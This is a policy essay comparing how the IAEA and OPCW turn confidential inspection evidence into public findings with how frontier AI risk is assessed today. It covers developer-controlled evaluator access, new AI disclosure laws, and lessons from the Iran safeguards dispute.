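# Where nuclear and chemical verification reporting fails as a model for AI risk assessment

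## How confidential inspection data become public findings, and how AI risk is assessed now

Two international organisations have long published conclusions drawn from evidence they keep confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states have destroyed their chemical weapons and that their chemical industries are not making new ones. Both send inspectors into sensitive sites, then write a detailed account for governments and a shorter one for the public without the sensitive parts.

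Some people would like assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) to work the same way. A few private companies train the most capable ("frontier") models and hold much of the evidence about how dangerous those models may be. They have commercial reasons to keep that evidence confidential, and sometimes security reasons too, since a full account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help other attackers. A trusted body could avoid this problem by seeing all the evidence and publishing only its conclusion.

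The two agencies do verification, though, which means checking whether a party has kept a defined obligation. For AI, people mostly want risk assessment, which means judging how likely and how severe the harm from a system is, even if releasing it breaks no rule.

### The IAEA and its two documents

The process starts with a safeguards agreement, which binds a state to declare nuclear material to the IAEA and admit its inspectors. The IAEA says it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, which cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. Of those 182, 137 had also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

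A state sends the IAEA an initial report of the nuclear material it holds and updates that inventory with further reports. Inspectors then compare the reports with the material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's 2025 figures as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals checked for tampering. The IAEA also bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, which it can obtain without permission to enter a site.

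IAEA staff do most of the evaluation at headquarters, where they combine the inspection results with everything else the agency knows about the state. *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the IAEA's short official account of the method, lists four conditions for a conclusion: the agency has done enough work in the state, evaluated all the relevant information, dealt with any anomalies, and judged whether anything left over amounts to a concern.

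According to *IAEA Safeguards*, by Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues, the IAEA concentrated until 1991 on the material and facilities that states had declared. Undeclared nuclear work was then discovered in Iraq that checks of declarations had not revealed. The agency later began looking at each state as a whole. Its analysts now work through the technically feasible routes by which a state could get material for a bomb, including routes that run through undeclared sites.

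The IAEA reports the results once a year to its Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, in the confidential Safeguards Implementation Report. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a copy of which later appeared on an arms-control law blog, is marked "For official use only" and "Restricted Distribution". It includes states' failures to provide information or access, the estimated cost of safeguards in each state, and tables of inspection data for each state.

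On the opening pages, the Director General invites the Board to take note of the report and authorise the public release of two of its parts, the Safeguards Statement and the background to it. In the 2019 report, the Statement takes up two pages and the background about nineteen more. The tables for individual states begin on page 70 and run past page 90.

So the public document is an extract from the confidential one, not a separate account written for the press. The governors have both the published sentences and the pages behind them, and could object if the two did not match. This check is real but limited, because the governors see a report and not the raw inspection files. The practice continues. In June 2026, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026), a statement to the Board by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna on the report for 2025, supported "partial release as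 proposed".

Hibbs and colleagues date regular publication of the Statement to 1979. It uses standard wording for groups of states rather than grading each country's conduct, and the wording depends on which agreements are in force and what the agency was able to establish. For 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states. For 75 of those 175, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, which is its strongest finding. It declined to draw a conclusion for the other 15 states, which had an outdated form of a protocol for states with little or no nuclear material.

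The agency also declines to draw conclusions in harder cases. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) records that for 2025 the agency could draw no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several of its facilities. From such an admission, the public learns that the inspectors lacked what they needed, without learning anything they had seen.

### The OPCW and its two documents

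The OPCW does the corresponding work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which had 193 member states at the end of 2024. For most of its history, its largest task was monitoring the destruction of stockpiles. Inspectors were continuously present at working destruction plants, where they followed the process on instruments and took samples to confirm which agent was being destroyed. The last declared stockpile, in the United States, was gone by July 2023. OPCW (2025) reports that declared weapons in the most dangerous category totaled about 70,500 tonnes, all of it accounted for.

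Most inspections now take place at industrial sites, which accounted for 200 of the 229 inspections in 2024. States declare plants that make or handle chemicals on the Convention's three lists ("schedules"), as well as many general chemical plants, and inspectors visit a selection. The OPCW's *Summary of Verification Activities in 2017* (2018) reports that inspectors visited 241 of 4,851 inspectable sites that year, about 5%. They visited 41% of the facilities for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have the fewest peaceful uses, and 4% of the general chemical plants, where random choice plays a large part in selection.

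The organisation also carries out investigations that can't be scheduled in advance. It has spent more than a decade trying to establish what Syria left out of its declarations. In 2024 it sent a team to Ukraine to collect samples and documents after a reported incident with a toxic chemical, and two designated laboratories found the riot-control agent CS in the samples. The Convention also allows one member to demand a challenge inspection of another, but no member did so in 2017 or 2024.

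Like the IAEA, the OPCW receives far more information than it publishes. In 2017 member states sent it 1,046 declarations and related documents, totaling 10,671 pages, some of them over a secure channel built for classified material. Staff use these documents and the inspection results to prepare a classified Verification Implementation Report for member states and an unclassified summary for the public. The 2017 summary is meant to give states continued assurance that others are complying and to inform a wider audience. The OPCW notes that it is especially useful to governments with no delegation in The Hague. The unclassified summary for 2018 (OPCW, 2019) has a similar structure.

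These summaries include more about activity than about findings. The 2017 overview, for instance, reports that 24 inspections raised issues needing further attention, 23 of them in industry, but does not name the plants or the countries. The OPCW's annual report on 2024 still refers to one state that once possessed chemical weapons only as "A State Party", because that state asked the OPCW to treat its name as highly protected information.

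The public record may show only that a report exists. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) gives the title, number and date of a report on the work of the team examining Syria's declarations, and otherwise notes only that the Council had received it. Most people, unlike diplomats, cannot follow up such an entry, but they at least know that the report exists and who has it.

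### Who assesses the risk of AI models

AI has no such chain, and most of what the public knows about a new frontier model comes from the company that built it. When developers release a major model, they commonly publish a system card, which describes the model, the tests they ran on it and the safeguards they added. Some also publish risk reports, which explain why they think the remaining danger is acceptable. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models, generally by arrangement with the developer and with whatever access it grants.

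Two large expert groups then review the whole field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and 91 co-authors, synthesises the scientific evidence on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, England, mandated the series. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content.

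The newer group is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. One of its two chairs is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the safety report. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

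The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains the plainest official description so far of who holds the evidence. The panel found that the law requires some disclosures, but "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". The companies under evaluation also largely design the evaluation methods. Several leading developers have begun to hold back models that pass certain risk thresholds, but the developers set those thresholds themselves, and nobody outside verifies them in any standard way.

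The panel compares AI with medicines and aircraft, where independent assessment is routine. Without something similar for AI, in its view, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". As an example of what deeper access would allow, the panel describes a classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to predict whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can assess such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its activations.

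The panel's account is based on the broad consensus of 40 specialists, not on an audit. The panel does not estimate how much developers hold back, and it is hard to see how anyone outside the companies could. A developer might be sharing nearly everything that matters, but a government would have no good way to tell. The panel's account seems difficult to dispute on that narrower point.

AI developers appear to have more control over risk reporting than inspected parties have in nuclear and chemical verification. The IAEA, which does not own the reactors, holds the confidential file, and a board of governments reads a long report on it before the public reads a short one. In AI, the developer holds the confidential file and also writes the public summary. The two expert panels produce public documents, but they inspect nothing and have no restricted report to support the published one. Government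 institutes come closest to the agencies' position because they sometimes see material that the public does not, but they see it because a company has decided to show them.

### The "IAEA for AI" and a narrower question

Proposals to fill this gap with an international agency became prominent in 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and two colleagues suggested an oversight body for advanced AI similar to the IAEA. The United States had proposed a more radical form of international control for nuclear technology in 1946. Its Baruch Plan, presented to the United Nations, would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA, created a decade later, is much less restrictive, as states keep their reactors and accept inspectors.

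*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They fall into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Some of the proposals have little to do with inspection. One adapts nuclear deterrence by having rival powers threaten each other's AI infrastructure. Another would restrict the supply of advanced chips, much as governments restrict fissile material.

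Hatz also collects the objections. Stewart pointed out in 2023 that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the research and development. Other critics add that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, and that its development is fast and uncertain. They also note that experts disagree about what the risks of AI are, whereas the danger of a nuclear explosion is undisputed.

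Hatz accepts most of these differences but denies that they settle the matter. Much of the literature uses the nuclear case to describe strategic problems precisely, widen the range of policies that people will consider, and find out what would fail, rather than proposing to copy it. If a nuclear policy succeeded for reasons that do not hold for AI, that is also a lesson, and perhaps a more useful one. This seems right, but the count of 43 measures how people use the analogy, not how many experts find it convincing. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, so a critic who simply thought the comparison a waste of time would be unlikely to appear.

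The IAEA and the OPCW protect the evidence they collect, give a detailed account to a few readers, and publish a finding that others can rely on without seeing the rest. Most of this argument is about whether the world should have an AI treaty or agency, and what powers it should have. Whether AI assessors can copy the two agencies' way of reporting is a narrower question, and a person's view on a treaty doesn't settle whether they think such reporting would work or want it.

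The familiar objections also carry different weight for reporting than for a treaty. The difficulty of detecting AI matters a great deal to a treaty against secret training runs, but much less to a public finding about a model that a company has already announced and millions of people are using. Private ownership matters more for reporting, because the firms hold the test records, the logs and the models themselves, and any finding worth publishing would have to start from those.

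## Obtaining the evidence: treaty duties and developers' consent

The IAEA and the OPCW have a legal right to evidence. A government that joins the relevant treaty promises to declare certain things and let inspectors check them, and it can't withdraw that promise just because a particular inspection has become awkward. AI evaluators mostly depend on a developer's permission, which limits what they see and what the public can learn when the evaluators see nothing.

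### What a state has to hand over

The template for comprehensive safeguards agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Its first paragraph contains the state's basic promise to accept safeguards, and the rest sets out the paperwork and inspections needed to carry out that promise.

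The state must keep national accounts of its nuclear material. It must submit an initial report within about a month of the agreement taking effect and draw up a new balance after every physical stocktaking. It must also provide the design of each facility so that inspectors can work out where material could leave unnoticed. If an unusual event may have caused a loss of material, the state must submit a special report without delay.

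The IAEA's routine access is limited. Inspectors go to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities, the state can object to individual inspectors, and the agency usually gives at least 24 hours' notice for the most sensitive sites and a week's for others. The IAEA must also protect any commercial and industrial secrets it learns.

The Chemical Weapons Convention works in much the same way. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and must then destroy both under inspection. It must also submit industrial declarations every year and admit inspectors to the plants the OPCW selects, most of which are privately owned. The notice period is two to five days for most industrial sites.

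### Special and challenge inspections

Both systems also provide for cases in which ordinary declarations and visits are not enough. The IAEA can request a special inspection if it considers a state's information, including its explanations, inadequate. The inspection can include places the state never declared. The IAEA and the state have to consult first. If the state still refuses, the Board of Governors can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without delay.

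The IAEA has hardly ever used its power to request special inspections. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government fell, and inspectors confirmed that the old government had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium. In February 1993 the IAEA requested access to two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding undeclared nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states accept safeguards. There is no formal request since then in the public record.

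Inspectors never got into the two North Korean sites. The Board could still find North Korea in breach and report it to the UN Security Council without proving what was in the ground, because North Korea had a duty to grant the access it refused. Where access is a duty, inspectors can publish a refusal as a fact, and this refusal mattered more to other governments than most of what inspectors had found elsewhere.

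The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is stronger on paper. Any member can request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The state can protect unrelated secrets through managed access, for example by covering documents, but it must then make a reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

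By the end of 2024, 27 years after the Convention came into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection. Perhaps the threat of one keeps governments honest, or perhaps governments avoid requesting one because they fear the embarrassment of finding nothing or a challenge in return. The record fits both explanations, so it would be a mistake to credit the agencies' published findings to these exceptional powers. Nearly all the evidence comes from routine treaty duties.

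### How the IAEA reported what it could no longer verify in Iran

Iran's comprehensive agreement has been in force since May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance because Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States followed on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspecting and withdrew its staff.

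In July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, replied that nothing allowed Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report from late February, the agency spent the following months asking Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for new design information on the bombed facilities. It also reminded Iran that its checks were already overdue, because it aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month.

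Iran let inspectors return to the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the end of August 2025. By late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. But Iran gave them no access to the bombed facilities and sent no reports on those sites. Iran had signed an agreement on procedures in Cairo in September, but declared it terminated on 20 November.

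By then the agency had lost continuity of knowledge. Inspectors can normally rely on last year's measurement of a container if its seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing unusual. Once continuity is lost, the old measurement no longer establishes what is there now. New cameras can't fill the gap, so inspectors have to find the material and measure it again. The IAEA told its members in November 2025 that it had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the declared material at the affected facilities, and that verification was "long overdue", according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*.

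In January 2026 the agency warned Iran that, without reports and access, its yearly finding could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Inspections stopped again when the United States and Israel launched further attacks on 28 February, and resumed only at Bushehr in early June.

Grossi's report of 4 June 2026 for the IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. A footnote adds that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. However, the agency writes that it cannot provide "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stock.

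The agency also reports that it cannot confirm that Iran has suspended enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water work, as Security Council resolutions require, and that it does not know the size of the uranium stock or how many centrifuges Iran has. It dates these gaps separately. In February 2021, more than four years before the war, inspectors lost access to the centrifuge workshops and Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol. The agency says that until Iran applies the Protocol again, it can give no credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

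Some of the wording has legal consequences, because Iran's agreement allows the Board to go to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board used those words on 12 June 2025 and again in its resolution of 10 June 2026, which the IAEA published under the same title as Grossi's report (2026). The 2026 resolution also repeats "essential and urgent" and cites the lack of an agency conclusion for 2025.

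Iran supplied nothing further over the summer. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) describes this as the first such step in 20 years. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that the referral was a procedural step the IAEA's Statute had required since the finding of June 2025. The Board had postponed it for over a year to give Iran time.

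The latest report, from 13 November, adds a concern about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it on the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Grossi told the Board the quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr.

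None of this is a finding that Iran diverted uranium, and the agency is careful never to suggest that it did. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained of a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and insisted that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. The four Western governments reply that there is no technical reason inspectors can't return. A reader can side with either and still rely on the agency's account of what it has and hasn't seen.

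Press accounts don't always keep the IAEA's careful wording. The Associated Press cites the IAEA as saying that Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg, but the agency's June report gives that figure only as an estimate for a day in June 2025. People can check the original, though, because the Board released both the February and June reports within a week of their dates. Journalists saw the November report on the day the agency circulated it.

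The duty produced a public record of refusal, but not the evidence. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that an international AI agency would need access to large data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He writes that the real IAEA arguably has similar strengths, and that hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet bombs were falling anyway. He still favours an "IAEA for AI", but thinks it could not on its own tell governments what to do about a party that refuses the rules.

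### Access by agreement

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The United States followed with its own, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Neither government gave its new institute the legal power to demand a model from a company. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes published a joint test of an Anthropic model that November.

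Developers who consent to testing can give very good access, so voluntary testing should be taken seriously. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given the two institutes early versions of its safeguards, internal documents about the safeguards' weak points, and live scores from the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. An inspector with a warrant might have struggled to get as much, because outsiders need the company's engineers to explain the material.

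The AI developer decides whether a test happens, when it starts and which version of the model the testers get, and it can attach conditions to what they publish. When the private evaluator METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed, to its credit, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. METR has also offered developers the option of withdrawing from an assessment silently, and readers would have no way to know if one did.

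International law doesn't fill the gap. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, points out that the OPCW has deep expertise in chemical weapons but cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model evaluations for review. Meanwhile, Anthropic was hiring a chemical weapons policy manager, whose work would include designing tests of its models' capabilities in that field. Sofi compares such people to verification officers who answer to a chief executive. The comparison is a little unfair, since their job is to manage a product's risks, not to verify a treaty, but Sofi is right that their findings go to the chief executive.

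Companies also make public promises about their own conduct. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company intends to manage catastrophic risks as its models improve. According to Sofi, earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a given capability threshold. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment with public goals that the company describes as non-binding. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

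The same revision promised more evidence: regular risk reports, outside expert review in high-risk cases, and a public safety roadmap against which Anthropic would grade itself. Anthropic also published and explained the change. On disclosure alone, version 3.0 may well be an improvement. But the new reports, like the old pause commitment, depend on a policy that Anthropic wrote and can rewrite again.

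Iran tried something similar in February 2021, when it stopped applying modified Code 3.1, a rule that requires a state to give the IAEA design information on a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The IAEA still counts this as a breach in its June 2026 report, and the Board stresses in its resolution that Iran cannot amend or suspend its agreement unilaterally. Unlike Anthropic's change, which is simply its current policy, Iran's therefore remains on the public record as a failure to meet an obligation.

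### What a withdrawal tells the reader

Suppose 100 developers agree to an outside assessment, and 20 of them are high-risk. Each high-risk developer has a 50% chance of withdrawing before the end, perhaps because the tests so far point to a bad result. Each of the others has a 5% chance. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Before anyone looks at a test result, each of the 100 firms has a 0.20 probability of being high-risk. On average, 10 of the 20 high-risk firms withdraw, and so do 4 of the other 80. Of the 14 firms that withdraw, 10 are high-risk, so the probability that a firm that withdrew is high-risk is 10/14, or about 0.71. Of the 86 that stay, 10 are high-risk, so the probability for a firm that stayed is 10/86, or about 0.12.

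If the assessor announces which firms withdrew, readers learn a great deal from that alone. If withdrawals are secret, every sentence in the report could be true, but it would omit the most informative fact, which is who withdrew. The report would cover 86 firms, about 12% of them high-risk, and a reader who took these for the whole group would think the industry safer than it is. A reader who suspected that some firms had withdrawn could correct the average, but still couldn't tell whether a missing firm had withdrawn or never taken part.

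The result depends on how often harmless firms withdraw. If each withdraws with probability 0.4 because testing takes up staff time or exposes trade secrets, 32 of them leave along with the 10 high-risk firms. The probability that a firm that withdrew is high-risk is then 10/42, or about 0.24, barely above the starting figure. Publicity therefore isn't enough, because a refusal is informative only if firms with nothing to hide rarely refuse. A legal duty helps by giving every firm a reason not to refuse.

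Publicity might also change developers' behaviour. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that, when a seller can prove a product's quality at no cost, buyers will assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. The best sellers then disclose, so the next best have to, and so on. AI developers would face the same pressure only if readers knew that a firm had been invited, and if taking part put little burden on it. Secret withdrawal prevents readers from knowing about the invitation, and it is doubtful that the burden would be small for a firm worried about its trade secrets.

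Even when a state has a legal duty to disclose, its refusal can be hard to interpret. Iran has some reason to hide the location of its uranium if it fears another air raid, whether or not it wants a bomb. The IAEA reports the refusal without having to determine Iran's motives, and leaves governments to draw their own conclusions.

### Where nuclear safeguards are voluntary too

States choose many of their nuclear obligations. The Additional Protocol is optional, and 47 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT do not have to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Instead, they have made "voluntary offers", in which each state lists some civilian facilities and the agency chooses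 which of them to safeguard. The agency's conclusion covers only the material in the facilities it selects.

An outdated protocol keeps the IAEA from drawing a conclusion for some states. It suspends both their duty to send an initial report and the agency's right to inspect. Thirteen states still had the protocol in June 2025, after six others had amended or cancelled theirs over the previous year.

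Like developers, states can change their commitments, in the sense that they can withdraw from a treaty. The NPT requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days'. North Korea announced its final withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003.

A state leaving a treaty has to do so more openly than a developer withdrawing consent. It must notify the other members and the Security Council and explain which extraordinary events led it to leave. The IAEA also publishes a list of the agreements each state has in force and varies its standard wording accordingly, so readers can see when a more limited conclusion results from more limited rights of access. An AI evaluator could do the same without a treaty if developers agreed. It would be harder to put developers in the position of a state such as Iran, which can keep inspectors out but can't stop the agency from reporting that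 it did so.

### What the new AI laws compel

Until recently there was little law for a frontier developer to refuse. That has begun to change in Europe and in two American states.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | What developers must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties apply since August 2025, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Technical documentation with test results, serious incident reports, and access to the model on demand | European Commission, mainly its AI Office |
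| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act | A safety framework and a report on each model | AI Office, with public summaries in some cases |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | A similar framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public and a new state office |

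The EU AI Act comes closest to a right of inspection. If a developer's documents are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's ordinary interface or by other means, including access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are only months old. The Act has no counterpart to the IAEA's yearly public statement, so a dispute over access could go on for some time without the public hearing of it.

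The Code of Practice explains how developers of the most capable models can meet the Act's requirements. A signatory normally gives the AI Office a nearly unredacted report on a new model by the time of release. The public may get a summary. When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the Act. The refusals were public, and the Commission can respond by requesting more information from a company that hasn't signed.

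SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own reports but gives California no right to enter a company or test a model. The reports must include a summary of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can redact trade secrets or security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. Incident reports go to the state in confidence, and the public sees only an anonymised yearly summary.

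The California law also affects promises like Anthropic's. A large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes. It may change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change. A company can therefore still drop a promise to pause, but it must do so publicly, and the state's attorney general can sue if it breaks the promise before dropping it. This duty is modest, but it lets outsiders identify a missing document or an unexplained change as a violation.

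Sofi finds these laws far too weak. Sofi's claim that none specifically addresses the weapons evaluations that companies now run internally seems overstated, since the Code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among those that signatories must always assess, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help in making such weapons. Sofi argues more convincingly that publishing a framework falls far short of submitting the evaluations themselves to an outside body with expertise and authority. The EU comes closest to requiring such submission, and no American state requires it.

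Congress could strengthen or weaken the US government's access to evidence from AI developers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over material on request, including code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They could not release a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill would give American officials a stronger claim to evidence than the IAEA has in most states.

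Other proposals would override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a moratorium on such laws 99 to 1 in July 2025, but that December President Trump signed an executive order calling for a single federal framework that would displace conflicting state rules. Such a federal law could end the disclosures that California requires and New York will soon require, unless Congress included equivalent ones.

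## Who owes the evidence and who owns it: states and private firms

The IAEA and the OPCW get evidence from private companies through governments, which answer to other governments for what the companies hand over. States sign the treaties, but companies own many of the sites that inspectors visit and many of the records they check there. People who doubt the comparison with AI often object that the two agencies deal with states, whereas AI belongs to firms, but this is only partly right. A law such as the EU AI Act can make a developer hand evidence to a regulator, but it doesn't make any government answer to other governments for that evidence.

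### Private plants that inspectors already visit

Inspectors made 200 visits to chemical industry sites in 39 countries in 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were to general chemical plants, which make ordinary organic chemicals with equipment that could also make weapons agents or their ingredients. Another 49 were to sites with Schedule 2 chemicals, which have limited commercial uses, and 10 were to makers of Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk. The remaining 11 were to Schedule 1 facilities, some of which belong to governments, such as Britain's at the Porton Down defence laboratory.

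At the end of 2024 the OPCW counted 5,072 inspectable sites in 80 countries, 4,441 of them general chemical plants. Its inspectors made 241 industry visits a year before the pandemic, but only about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021. The OPCW plans 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027. Britain backed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), but the Director-General warned at the same session that travel costs and poor security could prevent inspectors from completing the 2026 plan.

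Companies run nuclear sites too. Bruce Power, a private company, operates one of the world's largest nuclear power stations, in Ontario. German utility companies own part of Urenco, which enriches uranium in four countries. Urenco's centrifuge technology is a trade secret, and a state seeking a bomb would like to copy it. In the early 1980s, Urenco's home governments and several others agreed on a compromise with the IAEA. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, at about two hours' notice, to check that nobody has rearranged the pipework to make weapons-grade uranium.

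Private ownership did not keep inspectors out of these places, because each owner had a government that had promised to let them in.

### How the duty reaches a company

A government that has promised inspections needs legal power over its own companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires each member to pass laws that bar people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids. Each member must also have a National Authority to deal with the OPCW. According to OPCW guidance on national law, the authority can be one or two officials in a ministry or a whole agency.

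Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires anyone who works with certain toxic chemicals to give the government information and admit OPCW inspectors. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the National Authority collects data from about 350 organisations a year and submits the national declarations to the OPCW. Britain received five inspections in 2025, three of them at industrial sites.

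The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains to companies how an inspection works. The authority telephones the company as soon as the OPCW gives notice. Its escorts, usually two officials and a technical adviser from Porton Down, meet the inspectors at the airport, check their equipment against an approved list and stay with them throughout. Site staff give a briefing and often a tour. The inspectors then examine the plant and its sales, stock and production records. At sites with scheduled chemicals, they check whether the amounts bought, made, used, sold and lost add up.

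Before leaving, the inspectors show a draft report to the company and the authority. Both can propose corrections and ask the inspectors to remove business secrets. The escorts also make sure the inspectors' hard drives are blank and that no papers leave without the plant's consent. Some of this resembles AI evaluation, since METR also let OpenAI review its text. But the chemical company can't call off the inspection or use its review to withdraw from the process.

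The inspectors grade the problems they find. Small errors in a declaration, such as out-of-date ownership details, lead to a request for further information. Larger ones, such as an undeclared plant, become an "issue requiring further attention". If a plant lacks the necessary records or refuses access, the inspectors can record an "uncertainty", which suggests to every member state that the country may be breaking the treaty. In Britain the company may then face prosecution. In 2024 the OPCW recorded no uncertainties. Its inspectors raised issues requiring further attention in 11 inspections and recommended fuller declarations in 108.

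An uncertainty therefore puts the company under pressure from both the law and a government that has to explain itself to 192 other governments.

For some sites, the state and the OPCW also agree on the procedures in advance in a facility agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021), which applies the treaty to American companies, defines this as a site-specific agreement between the US government and the OPCW. The US government's model text, *Facility Agreements*, leaves a blank for the plant's name and address and does not make the company a party.

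Under managed access, a company can protect its secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers, clearing papers from desks and limiting how many inspectors enter a room. It can also offer "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose a building or a filing cabinet and the company opens it, after editing out unrelated secrets if necessary. The Australian Government (1994) wrote managed access and facility agreements into its own statute. The UK government tells companies to use such measures sparingly, since routine use makes inspectors suspicious.

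AI evaluators could use random selective access to choose which of a developer's test logs to inspect. It would be harder to let developers conceal sensitive information, as chemical companies can during inspections. The recipe for a new drug usually has no bearing on whether a plant makes nerve agent, so the company can hide it without weakening the inspection. But to understand a model's risk, an evaluator may need to see the training methods that the developer most wants to hide.

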